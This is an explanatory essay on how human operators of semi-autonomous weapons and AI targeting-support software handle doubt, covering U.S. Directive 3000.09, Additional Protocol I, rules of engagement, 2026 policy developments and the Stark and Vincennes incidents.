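# How human operators decide in doubt when using semi-autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems

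## The systems, and the choices they leave to the operator

Armed forces and police forces write rules on when their members may use force, but no set of rules covers every case. Researchers of war and policing have long asked what people do in the remaining cases. The question now also applies to people who use weapons that carry out parts of an attack by themselves, and to people who act on targets that software has proposed. An operator is the person who uses such a weapon or software and can start, approve, stop or refuse an action. Examples are a sailor at an air-defence console and a police officer whose phone shows an alert from a face-recognition system.

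In an invented case, an operator on a warship is watching a track, the moving symbol that the ship's computer draws for an object on its radar. The computer has labelled the track hostile. The ship's rules of engagement, a military authority's orders on when, where and how its forces may use force, require "positive identification" before anyone fires, but nobody has written down what counts as positive identification for this radar. The label might be enough by itself, it might be enough only if the object is also heading straight towards the ship, or somebody might have to see the aircraft. The object will be close enough to strike in one minute. The operator can fire, hold fire, radio a warning or ask a superior, who would have the same information and less than a minute to decide.

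### Operator default and preset

The operator default is what an operator habitually does when no rule or order settles the case. It differs between people. One operator fires when the label and course agree, while another holds fire until somebody confirms.

The word "default" also has a technical sense. The console may have a preset, a setting that determines what happens if the operator does nothing before the minute runs out. Somebody chooses the preset before the watch begins, and it works the same way for every operator.

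Suppose this operator tends to wait when unsure. In approval mode, the weapon acts only after the operator says yes, so waiting means the ship holds its fire. In veto mode, the weapon acts unless the operator says no in time, so waiting means the ship shoots. One therefore needs to know the preset to infer the operator's habit from a launch, or to predict from the habit whether a missile will launch.

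### Three kinds of weapon

Definitions usually start from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. This section uses the 2023 definitions, which distinguish systems by who picks the target.

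A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive gives the example of a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself after the operator picks the target and launches it. A newer example is the drone whose software takes over for the last 500 metres of its approach. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) describes such drones as common in the war between Russia and Ukraine. They are semi-autonomous as long as a person chose the target.

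A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, but the operator must make the selection. A "specific target group" must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks; "any tank of this model" does not qualify. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch. The directive counts these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on, so their category depends partly on how the crew behaves.

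An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and attack enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, is arguably one. People decide to launch a Harpy, but nobody needs to choose which radar it hits. Newer examples are harder to classify. CSIS calls the Russian V2U drone "fully autonomous" but also writes that no country has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, which suggests that even specialists use the term loosely.

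An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let its operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A typical example is a weapon that defends its own ship against a salvo of missiles arriving too fast, or in too great a number, for the crew to approve every shot. The operator watches and can stop the weapon, but the directive still classes it as autonomous because it selects the targets itself. Academic writers often say that a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon and "on the loop" of a supervised one, though these phrases match the directive's categories only roughly.

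The same weapon can move between categories, so knowing the model is not enough to know what choices its operator has. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final call on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in use.

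### Software that recommends and does not fire

An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not itself apply force. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems by what they produce. Some organise and present data about the past. Some make predictions, such as whether a person has links to an armed group, based on that person's contacts. Others recommend a course of action, which can include the choice of weapon. Many do more than one of these.

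Computers have helped commanders in this way for decades. Older programs follow fixed rules, such as a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always gives the same output. An operator who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. Newer programs extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and how they reach an output is often difficult to trace, so an operator in doubt has to look for other evidence about the target.

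The directive's three definitions all describe weapon systems, so none of them fits such software, which may put a building on a list but does not engage it. The U.S. Department of Defense also expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems from the directive. On a plain reading, the directive therefore covers a program that points out and ranks targets if engineers build it into a gun's fire control, but not if an analyst runs it on a separate computer at headquarters.

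CSIS argues that this line is in the wrong place because the directive's test is what a system does. Command software, it says, can already assign targets and work out when to strike them, and will soon do so without an operator, so it should count as an autonomous weapon even though it has no warhead. This seems right for software that sends orders directly to a munition, but much less persuasive for software whose output goes to a person who can refuse it. CSIS's own proposed definition still requires a system that can select and engage "without further intervention by a human operator", though a looser sentence in the same paper would include any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Whatever the software is called, as long as a person decides whether to act on its recommendation, the recommendation and the launch remain separate events, and the operator's doubt matters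 in the interval between them.

### A strike, step by step

Militaries divide the work of a strike in different ways. In a simple version, a planned strike on a vehicle that may be a rocket launcher goes through detection, identification, nomination, approval, engagement and then assessment.

The first step is detection, in which software searches drone video, satellite images and intercepted communications and marks the vehicle as worth a look. There is far too much material for people to review it all. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video by 2019. The operator can open the alert or skip it, and can also search where the software marked nothing. Operators with access to the settings can make the software more or less sensitive.

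At the identification step, the software labels the vehicle a "launcher" and often adds a score. The operator can accept the label, reject it, mark the vehicle as unknown, or ask for a second drone to look from another angle. A phrase like "positive identification" applies at this step. This is also the first step where automation bias can do harm. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert.

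Nomination puts the vehicle forward as a target. The software can rank it against other candidates, suggest a weapon and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. The staff can reorder the list, remove the vehicle, or send it back for vetting by other analysts.

An officer with the authority to approve the strike then decides whether to do so. The software may present a recommendation that already accounts for location, weapon effects and the rules of engagement. The officer can approve or refuse the strike, postpone it, demand a smaller weapon, set a condition ("only if the road is empty") or refer the decision to a superior. People easily forget the options between approval and refusal when they describe the choice as fire or hold.

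The choices an operator has during an engagement depend on the weapon. With a fire-and-forget missile, the last choice is usually whether to launch, while the operator of a remotely controlled drone can turn it away until late in its approach. According to Just Security, operators steered earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, until the final dive, but it could keep pursuing the selected target if the radio link failed. If a bus pulled up beside a targeted launcher after such a failure, the operator would not see the bus and could not stop the attack.

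The last step is assessment. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, but a person has to judge whether the vehicle was a launcher, whether to strike again, and whether to report a mistake. An operator who records every burnt-out vehicle as a destroyed launcher gives the next operator a false idea of how reliable the labels are.

Several people share these steps, and each rarely sees the whole process. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work, and they describe networks in which many people and machines each contribute a part. Doubt can be lost as information passes between them. For example, an analyst may think an object is probably a launcher but have to record it on a form that only has a box for "launcher". The approving officer then reads the identification as certain and may have less reason to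 hesitate than anyone else involved, despite having the most authority to stop the strike.

In this sequence people still start each action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report of June 2026, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision calls this the current practice and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If practice moved toward the new doctrine, fewer steps would require an operator's approval, and more would depend on an operator noticing a problem in time.

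### How a rule can leave a case open

Operators fall back on their defaults because the rules have gaps, and the gaps are of different kinds.

Sometimes the rules do not cover a situation. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

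Sometimes the rule is vague, usually because it uses words like "appropriate", "reasonable" or "feasible". For instance, an order may require all feasible checks before a strike without making clear whether waiting ten minutes for a second drone is feasible. The warship's "positive identification" rule is also vague, since it clearly applies to the track but what it requires is unclear.

Sometimes two rules conflict. A crew may have orders to shoot down any aircraft that makes an attack run at the ship, and orders never to fire into a civilian air corridor, when an aircraft makes an attack run inside the corridor.

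These gaps put different demands on the operator. When there is no rule, the operator has to guess what the rule-makers would have wanted. When a rule is vague, the operator has to decide how much certainty is enough, and when orders conflict, the operator has to choose which one to break. A procedure that helps with one gap may be useless for another. For example, a sharper definition of "positive identification" would not help the crew with the air corridor.

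The rules are often vague on purpose. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon is used. That is reasonable, since a missile defence at sea and a drone over a city need different levels of judgment. Britain and NATO have made the same choice. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But when drafters leave the level undefined, someone further down has to decide it, often with less time.

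### Who sets the default

The operator is the last of several people who decide what happens in doubt. States come first, and they have accepted few binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to Mother Jones, nearly 100 countries at talks in Geneva in November 2026 wanted to adopt binding rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The meeting agreed on two more years of work towards rules that may turn out to be optional. Each government therefore writes its own policy, and the American directive assigns duties to policy officials, weapon designers, the armed services and commanders.

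Commanders add orders for a particular operation. They can tell crews whether to hold fire or protect the ship when in doubt, or leave the point open. Designers decide how much evidence the system needs before it marks a contact as hostile, how prominently the screen shows uncertainty, and often which preset the weapon is delivered with. The unit adds its drills and its members' actual practice, which may differ from its written rules. The individual operator then decides within these conditions, influenced by temperament, experience and perhaps lack of sleep.

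These people may disagree, and may never have spoken to each other. A commander can order restraint on a ship whose weapon will fire if nobody objects. A lawyer, an engineer and the captain each had more than a minute to prepare for the warship's unidentified track. The lawyer could have defined "positive identification" for that radar months ago, the engineer could have made the label show how weak its evidence was, and the captain could have said what to do when the label and the definition conflicted.

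## What the written rules say when an operator is in doubt

The law of armed conflict binds operators whatever their own military has ordered. Its most explicit rules on doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined.

### Doubt about who or what the target is

Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects, but only those "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house, a school or a place of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using such an object for military action must presume that the enemy is not.

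The presumption for objects therefore covers doubt about how an object is used, but offers little when the doubt is about what the object is. If the vehicle that software has labelled a rocket launcher is clearly a farm truck, and the doubt is whether someone has put rockets in it, Article 52(3) protects it. If the doubt is whether it is a farm truck or a purpose-built launcher, the wording does not clearly apply. A wrong label can therefore take a vehicle out of the presumption before the operator has considered whether there is any doubt. Article 50(1), which has no such limit, still protects the people in the vehicle.

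Article 49(3) also confines these protections mostly to civilians and civilian objects on land, so an aircraft approaching a warship over open sea depends on other law. The nearest equivalent is in the San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare that a group of lawyers and naval experts completed in 1994. Its presumption for aircraft exempt from attack, including civil airliners, again covers only doubt about what the aircraft are doing, but the warship's crew do not know whether the aircraft they are tracking is an airliner. Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty that covers civil wars, has no clause on doubt.

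### How much doubt is enough

Protocol I does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. If any doubt were enough, soldiers could hardly ever fire at someone out of uniform, because an innocent explanation nearly always remains possible. Requiring overwhelming doubt would leave almost everyone who needed the presumption unprotected.

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops or preserve the military situation.

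Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a different test in 2003, when they tried Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. They asked whether an attacker with the information available could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejected the standard of proof used in criminal trials and called for as much certainty as the attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances.

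These tests would probably give the same answer in most cases, but they differ when waiting endangers the attacker's own side. On the British view, that danger can outweigh the presumption. Under the Galić test, it leaves less time to find out who the target is, but it does not make a belief about the target any more reasonable.

The United States used to reject the presumption of civilian status. The Department of Defense wrote in its 2015 Law of War Manual that customary law contained no such presumption, and that commanders could act in doubtful cases on the information they had, though not on mere speculation. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage a defender to mix its forces with civilians.

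In July 2023 the department changed its position. Its updated manual requires commanders and other decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption goes further than Protocol I in one respect, because it covers all objects and not just typically civilian ones.

The updated text does not specify how strongly the information must indicate a military objective. The change therefore helps most when the operator sees only a shape on a screen, because the operator must now hold fire. It helps much less when the screen shows the label "launcher". Even if the label is wrong, it is information indicating a military objective, so the operator could reasonably think that the presumption no longer applies.

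### The duty to check and the duty to call off

Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, so an operator in doubt may have to check further before choosing whether to fire. Britain's 1998 statement defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. An operator with a spare drone and no urgency must therefore look again, while one whose ship has only a minute to respond may be unable to check anything further. The duty also applies to doubt about what an object is, so it covers some cases that Article 52(3) does not.

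The same article requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Doubt is enough to protect a person before the attack, but an operator who becomes unsure after launch has to stop only if one of these problems becomes apparent. The more sensible reading is that the presumption applies throughout the attack, so that serious new doubt about a person is a reason to stop, but the text does not say this explicitly.

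Britain also stated that the duty to cancel applies only to those who have the authority to cancel and are practically able to do so. It therefore binds an operator who can still steer a drone away, but not one who has launched a fire-and-forget missile. This is fair to the operator, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but an engineer who leaves out the abort button also removes the legal duty to cancel. The only safeguard left is then the checks before launch.

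### What silence means in rules of engagement

Rules of engagement must stay within the law of armed conflict and are often stricter than it. No set of orders covers every target and tactic, so a commander needs to know whether troops may do something the orders don't mention. Military lawyers usually describe the American standing rules as permissive, meaning that troops may do anything that nobody has restricted, and NATO's rules as restrictive, meaning that troops may do only what somebody has authorised.

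Under the standing rules of engagement that the Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision. This permission does not by itself make anyone a target. If a competent authority has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members whatever they are doing. Otherwise, troops mostly have to rely on self-defence.

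NATO keeps a catalogue of numbered measures in MC 362/1, and the North Atlantic Council, its governing body, approves a selection for each operation. Apart from self-defence, troops get their authority to use force from that selection. The catalogue also contains prohibitions. These would be unnecessary if anything not authorised were always forbidden, so at least some of the drafters seem to have worried that troops would treat whatever the rules didn't mention as permitted. Although NATO's approach is called "restrictive", a NATO operation with generous permissions can leave its operators more freedom than an American one with a long list of restrictions.

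Suppose a team has a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its operator picks a target. Software proposes a fuel lorry supplying an enemy brigade. The orders cover the brigade's tanks and guns but do not mention lorries. Everybody agrees that the lorry belongs to the enemy army, and it is a lawful target.

Under American rules, if the authorities have declared the enemy army hostile, the operator may strike the fuel lorry once the Article 57-type checks are complete, because no restriction applies to fuel lorries. This permissive system depends on superiors thinking of the necessary restrictions in advance. Under NATO rules that permit strikes only on tanks and guns, the operator has to hold fire and send a request up the chain. This restrictive system depends on operators having time to ask, and the lorry gets away if the radio fails.

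If the lorry instead had no markings and might belong to a fuel merchant from the next village, the permissive rule wouldn't help the American operator. It gives the team authority to hit enemy lorries but doesn't establish whether this is one. A permission that named fuel lorries wouldn't help the NATO operator either, for the same reason. Both would have to return to the presumption and the duty to verify. Under pressure, operators can easily confuse doubt about their authority with doubt about what the target is, because both feel like the question "am I allowed to shoot at this?" Both sets of rules also preserve self-defence, including against hostile intent (the threat of imminent force), so the operator would have to reassess the situation if the lorry accelerated towards the team's position.

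### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 deals mainly with how people build, test and field a weapon, and only briefly with the moment of use. It attaches a set of duties to the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Designers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or request more operator input. The screen and controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator controls and which the weapon will take by itself. They must also show the weapon's status and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

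Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode do not need this approval, presumably because a person selects each target. How well that person selects targets therefore matters more, but no senior official has to examine it. The ordinary duties of design, testing and legal review still apply to these weapons.

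Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with how it was designed, tested and approved, and with how its operators were trained. The armed services must certify that the operators have completed that training. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

A weapon that cannot do what its operator intended must therefore stop or ask the operator, but the directive has no matching instruction for how the operator should respond. The requirement of "appropriate care" refers the operator back to the law and the rules of engagement, where the uncertainty came from. The directive does not favour holding fire either. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging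 targets". The directive also does not require a person to approve every attack, which is why, as NDTV notes, its wording falls well short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

### Does any of this reach targeting software?

People who worry about AI decision-support systems mainly object that the directive does not cover these systems. An analyst who uses targeting software at headquarters therefore gets none of the directive's guarantees of clear screens, certified training and testing.

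Other guidance covers such programs but has less force. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, which cover oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects. The projects included tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

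Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common this is, and some of them were at an early stage. Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the tenets. But the GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that the document is a memo and "not a department instruction". An operator using one of these tools cannot assume that its makers had to meet the standards for a missile.

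The counter-argument is that existing law already covers the software, because it covers the attack. Article 57 applies to whoever plans or decides on a strike, whether the target came from a scout, an informer or a computer. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law applies even to autonomous weapons, without any new treaty. According to NDTV, American targeting doctrine also holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. On this view, a separate rule for software would add paperwork and might make it less clear that a human is responsible for the strike.

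This argument is correct about who must answer for an attack, but it is weaker on prevention. Article 57 requires feasible checks, and which checks are feasible depends heavily on what the software shows. If it does not display the source of a label, the operator cannot check the source, and no one is clearly responsible for that under the law.

Command responsibility also has a narrower meaning in criminal law than in everyday military speech. A superior is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, and an operator who honestly believed a wrong label from the software will usually not have committed a crime. A wrong label may therefore lead to a family's death without a criminal case against anybody. A military can still discipline people for carelessness or relieve a commander, but to do so it needs some standard of care for using the software.

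### The revision due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and also ordered annual reviews. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision. It may have issued one without releasing it, but outsiders can hold the department only to the 2023 text.

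CSIS reads the memorandum as support for extending the directive to targeting software, and it has two good reasons. The memorandum treats AI as a stack of layers, from chips to applications, and it requires "controllability" of all AI technologies that the national security agencies adopt. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A tool that proposes targets would have to meet the same requirement as a drone.

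CSIS also claims that the memorandum places accountability at every level of command, but that reads too much into the text. The passage makes commanders accountable for "these obligations", which concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, not mistaken strikes abroad.

Another paragraph of the memorandum may matter more for decision-support systems. It required officials to issue, within the same 90 days, a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems generally, including reporting requirements. Such a policy could impose duties on targeting software even if no one calls it a weapon. The memorandum also rescinded its predecessor, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

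### Suppliers' limits

Companies that sell AI to the military can also set conditions on its use. The best-known case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. NDTV reports that Anthropic supplied tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. The two fell out because the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. One argument for such limits is that a maker may know better than the buyer where its model fails. The government argues that lawful command should decide how the military fights. NSPM-11 does not name Anthropic, but it requires agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with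 companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An American appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). That victory does not settle whether the models are reliable enough. A supplier's limit could prevent an operator from using a system in a way that every commander in the chain had approved, while removing the limit would leave only the military's own rules.

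### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders depend on the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

The passage on AI starting actions while humans monitor is in a new chapter on the future of targeting, which also suggests that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter shows how the authors expect practice to change, and future editions and purchases may follow that direction, but it does not authorise anyone to use such a system now.

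The doctrine contains cautions but few instructions for operators in doubt. It says the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human ...". An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting says that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply any.

An operator could follow all of this and still not know whether a label from one sensor is enough, or who should do the second check. The doctrine also suggests that AI may compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target. This could help an operator in doubt, but it could also produce three confirmations that all repeat the same model's mistake.

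### The defence bill in Congress

The directive is a department policy that a later secretary can rewrite, while a statute would be harder to change. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence authorisation bill to keep humans in authority over the lethal use of force. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A duty that applies to lethal force itself, rather than to a category of weapon, could cover the software that the directive leaves out, depending on the final wording.

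Approval by a panel is an early step, and the bill was still unfinished in the second half of November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed it on November 17 among the things Congress had yet to negotiate and pass. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* also said that work on a joint House and Senate text was under way. Negotiators can drop or soften provisions at this stage.

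Congress also has little time left. The Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to start again, though perhaps with a friendlier majority. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to use this year's bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. For now, none of this gives American operators a new statutory duty.

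### The Geneva talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners hoped for another protocol on autonomous weapons. Before the review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements for an instrument on these weapons but had not decided whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on states to use those elements as the basis for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

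The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. It chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", its president explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A binding protocol is still possible, as the UN's disarmament chief stressed in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and noted that 163 states had supported a call for such negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

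That majority has limited power because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced negotiators to cancel some formal meetings, and that they then spent hours of the last night on a few words. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare a process outside the convention. A treaty made that way could be stricter, but the states that make and use most of these weapons might not join it.

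Even a strong protocol would leave much of the operator's problem unsolved, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. A person who approves a target that software has proposed, and then launches a missile at it, is using a decision-support system and a semi-autonomous weapon. That person's duties when in doubt would still come from the presumption of civilian status, the duty to verify and whatever the rules of engagement cover.

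## Military doctrine on restraint and escalation

Operators whose orders do not cover a target may still fire in self-defence. Military doctrine sets how early they may do so and what they should try first. Over the past forty years, the concern behind American doctrine has shifted back and forth between firing too late and killing the wrong people.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

The 2005 US standing rules of engagement allow self-defence in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against people or property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these.

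A hostile act usually leaves evidence, such as a muzzle flash or a hole in the hull, so the operator knows that somebody fired but may not know who. Hostile intent concerns something that has not happened yet, so the operator has to infer it from signs like course, speed and silence on the radio, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

The rules give operators little help in inferring hostile intent. Under them, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, troops should consider all the facts known to them at the time, and people at any level may make the judgment. The rules contain no checklist of hostile behaviour, which is sensible because an enemy could learn it and avoid everything on it. But this also means two operators can watch the same aircraft and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

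An operator could avoid having to judge intent by waiting for a hostile act. Infantry behind a wall can sometimes wait, but a ship's crew often can't, because the first hostile act may be a missile that sinks the ship. The faster and more destructive the enemy's weapons are, the more the operator has to rely on judging intent.

### Warn, show, disable, kill

Escalation of force is a procedure that helps soldiers judge whether someone is a threat. Suppose a car drives towards a military checkpoint without slowing down. The soldiers first warn the driver with signs, lights and shouting. If the car keeps coming, they show they are ready to use force by raising their rifles or, where their orders allow it, firing a warning shot. Next they try to disable the car by shooting at the tyres or engine. If that fails, they shoot the driver. Soldiers may skip steps when they have no time, and the standing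 rules call for a warning only when time and circumstances permit.

The warning steps give the driver a chance to stop and help the soldiers judge the driver's intent. Most innocent drivers brake when someone points a rifle at them, so a driver who continues is more likely to be an attacker. This inference holds only if the driver noticed and understood the warning. An innocent driver who hears a shot without seeing where it came from may well accelerate.

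Most of these steps are impossible with a remote weapon. People on the ground cannot hear a drone operator shout or see the operator raise a rifle. The operator could fire at empty ground as a warning, but a real enemy would then know to run. A loitering munition with an explosive warhead cannot disable a car and then wait to see what the driver does, so its operator goes straight from watching to killing. But the operator is not in the car's path and can keep watching for longer, unless the car is about to reach friendly troops.

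When a threat approaches quickly, some of the steps that normally come before destructive force are unavailable, and which ones depends on the threat. A warship can warn an approaching aircraft by radio, and it can show its readiness by pointing a fire-control radar at it, which a fighter pilot's instruments will usually detect. But the crew cannot use an anti-aircraft missile just to disable the aircraft, as a soldier might stop a car by shooting at its tyres. If the approaching object is itself a missile, the crew has nobody to warn and can only try to stop it. A small drone's pilot may be miles away and out of contact, but jamming the radio link can sometimes disable the drone without destroying it.

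### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in the Persian Gulf. Thirty-seven sailors died, and the ship never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official investigation. The copy released by the US Navy (2018) has the opinions section blacked out but includes a detailed timeline. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes Sharp's work as more authoritative than a parallel inquiry by a House committee, because Sharp's team cross-examined everyone involved, while the House staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

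The rules in force that night already allowed the crew to act before being attacked. Captains were to ask unidentified and potentially hostile aircraft to identify themselves, then warn them, then do something else to attract their attention. The rules included the lines "Do not stop after just one step" and "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Staff officers had told the crew that a deliberate attack on an American vessel was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The day before, the captain had attended a briefing on recent Iraqi attack flights.

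At 21:03 the fighter was 43 nautical miles away. A petty officer asked the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's combat centre, for permission to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer answered, "No, wait." He and others on watch assumed the aircraft would fly harmlessly past and were preparing to collect data for a report on it. At 21:05 the fighter turned towards the ship, but nobody in the combat centre noticed.

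The pilot launched the first missile at about 21:07. Around then, the tactical action officer noticed the aircraft's change of course and ordered warnings. The first warning went out at 21:08, about five minutes after the petty officer had proposed it, and the pilot fired again in the same minute. An ensign hurried to the weapons control console and had to ask the ship's second-in-command, who had come in on administrative business, to get out of the chair. The first missile hit at 21:09, while the ship's anti-missile gun was still on stand-by.

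The timeline suggests that the failure aboard the Stark came before the point at which people usually say the crew held its fire too long. The crew never got as far as deciding whether to fire, because it had not taken the steps that would have shown whether it needed to. This habit is easy to understand, since Iraqi aircraft regularly flew attack missions against shipping in the Gulf, including two that same morning, and none had attacked an American warship.

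The Stark's crew had permission to defend the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended against hostile intent before the ship was hit. The Navy let the captain and the tactical action officer resign without courts-martial.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The American command nevertheless revised the rules. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes the new version. In a covering letter, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the revision clarified captains' authority to act on hostile intent and emphasised that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The old rules had said much the same, so the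 revision probably changed the emphasis. This is hard to confirm because the published investigations omit much of the text of both versions.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

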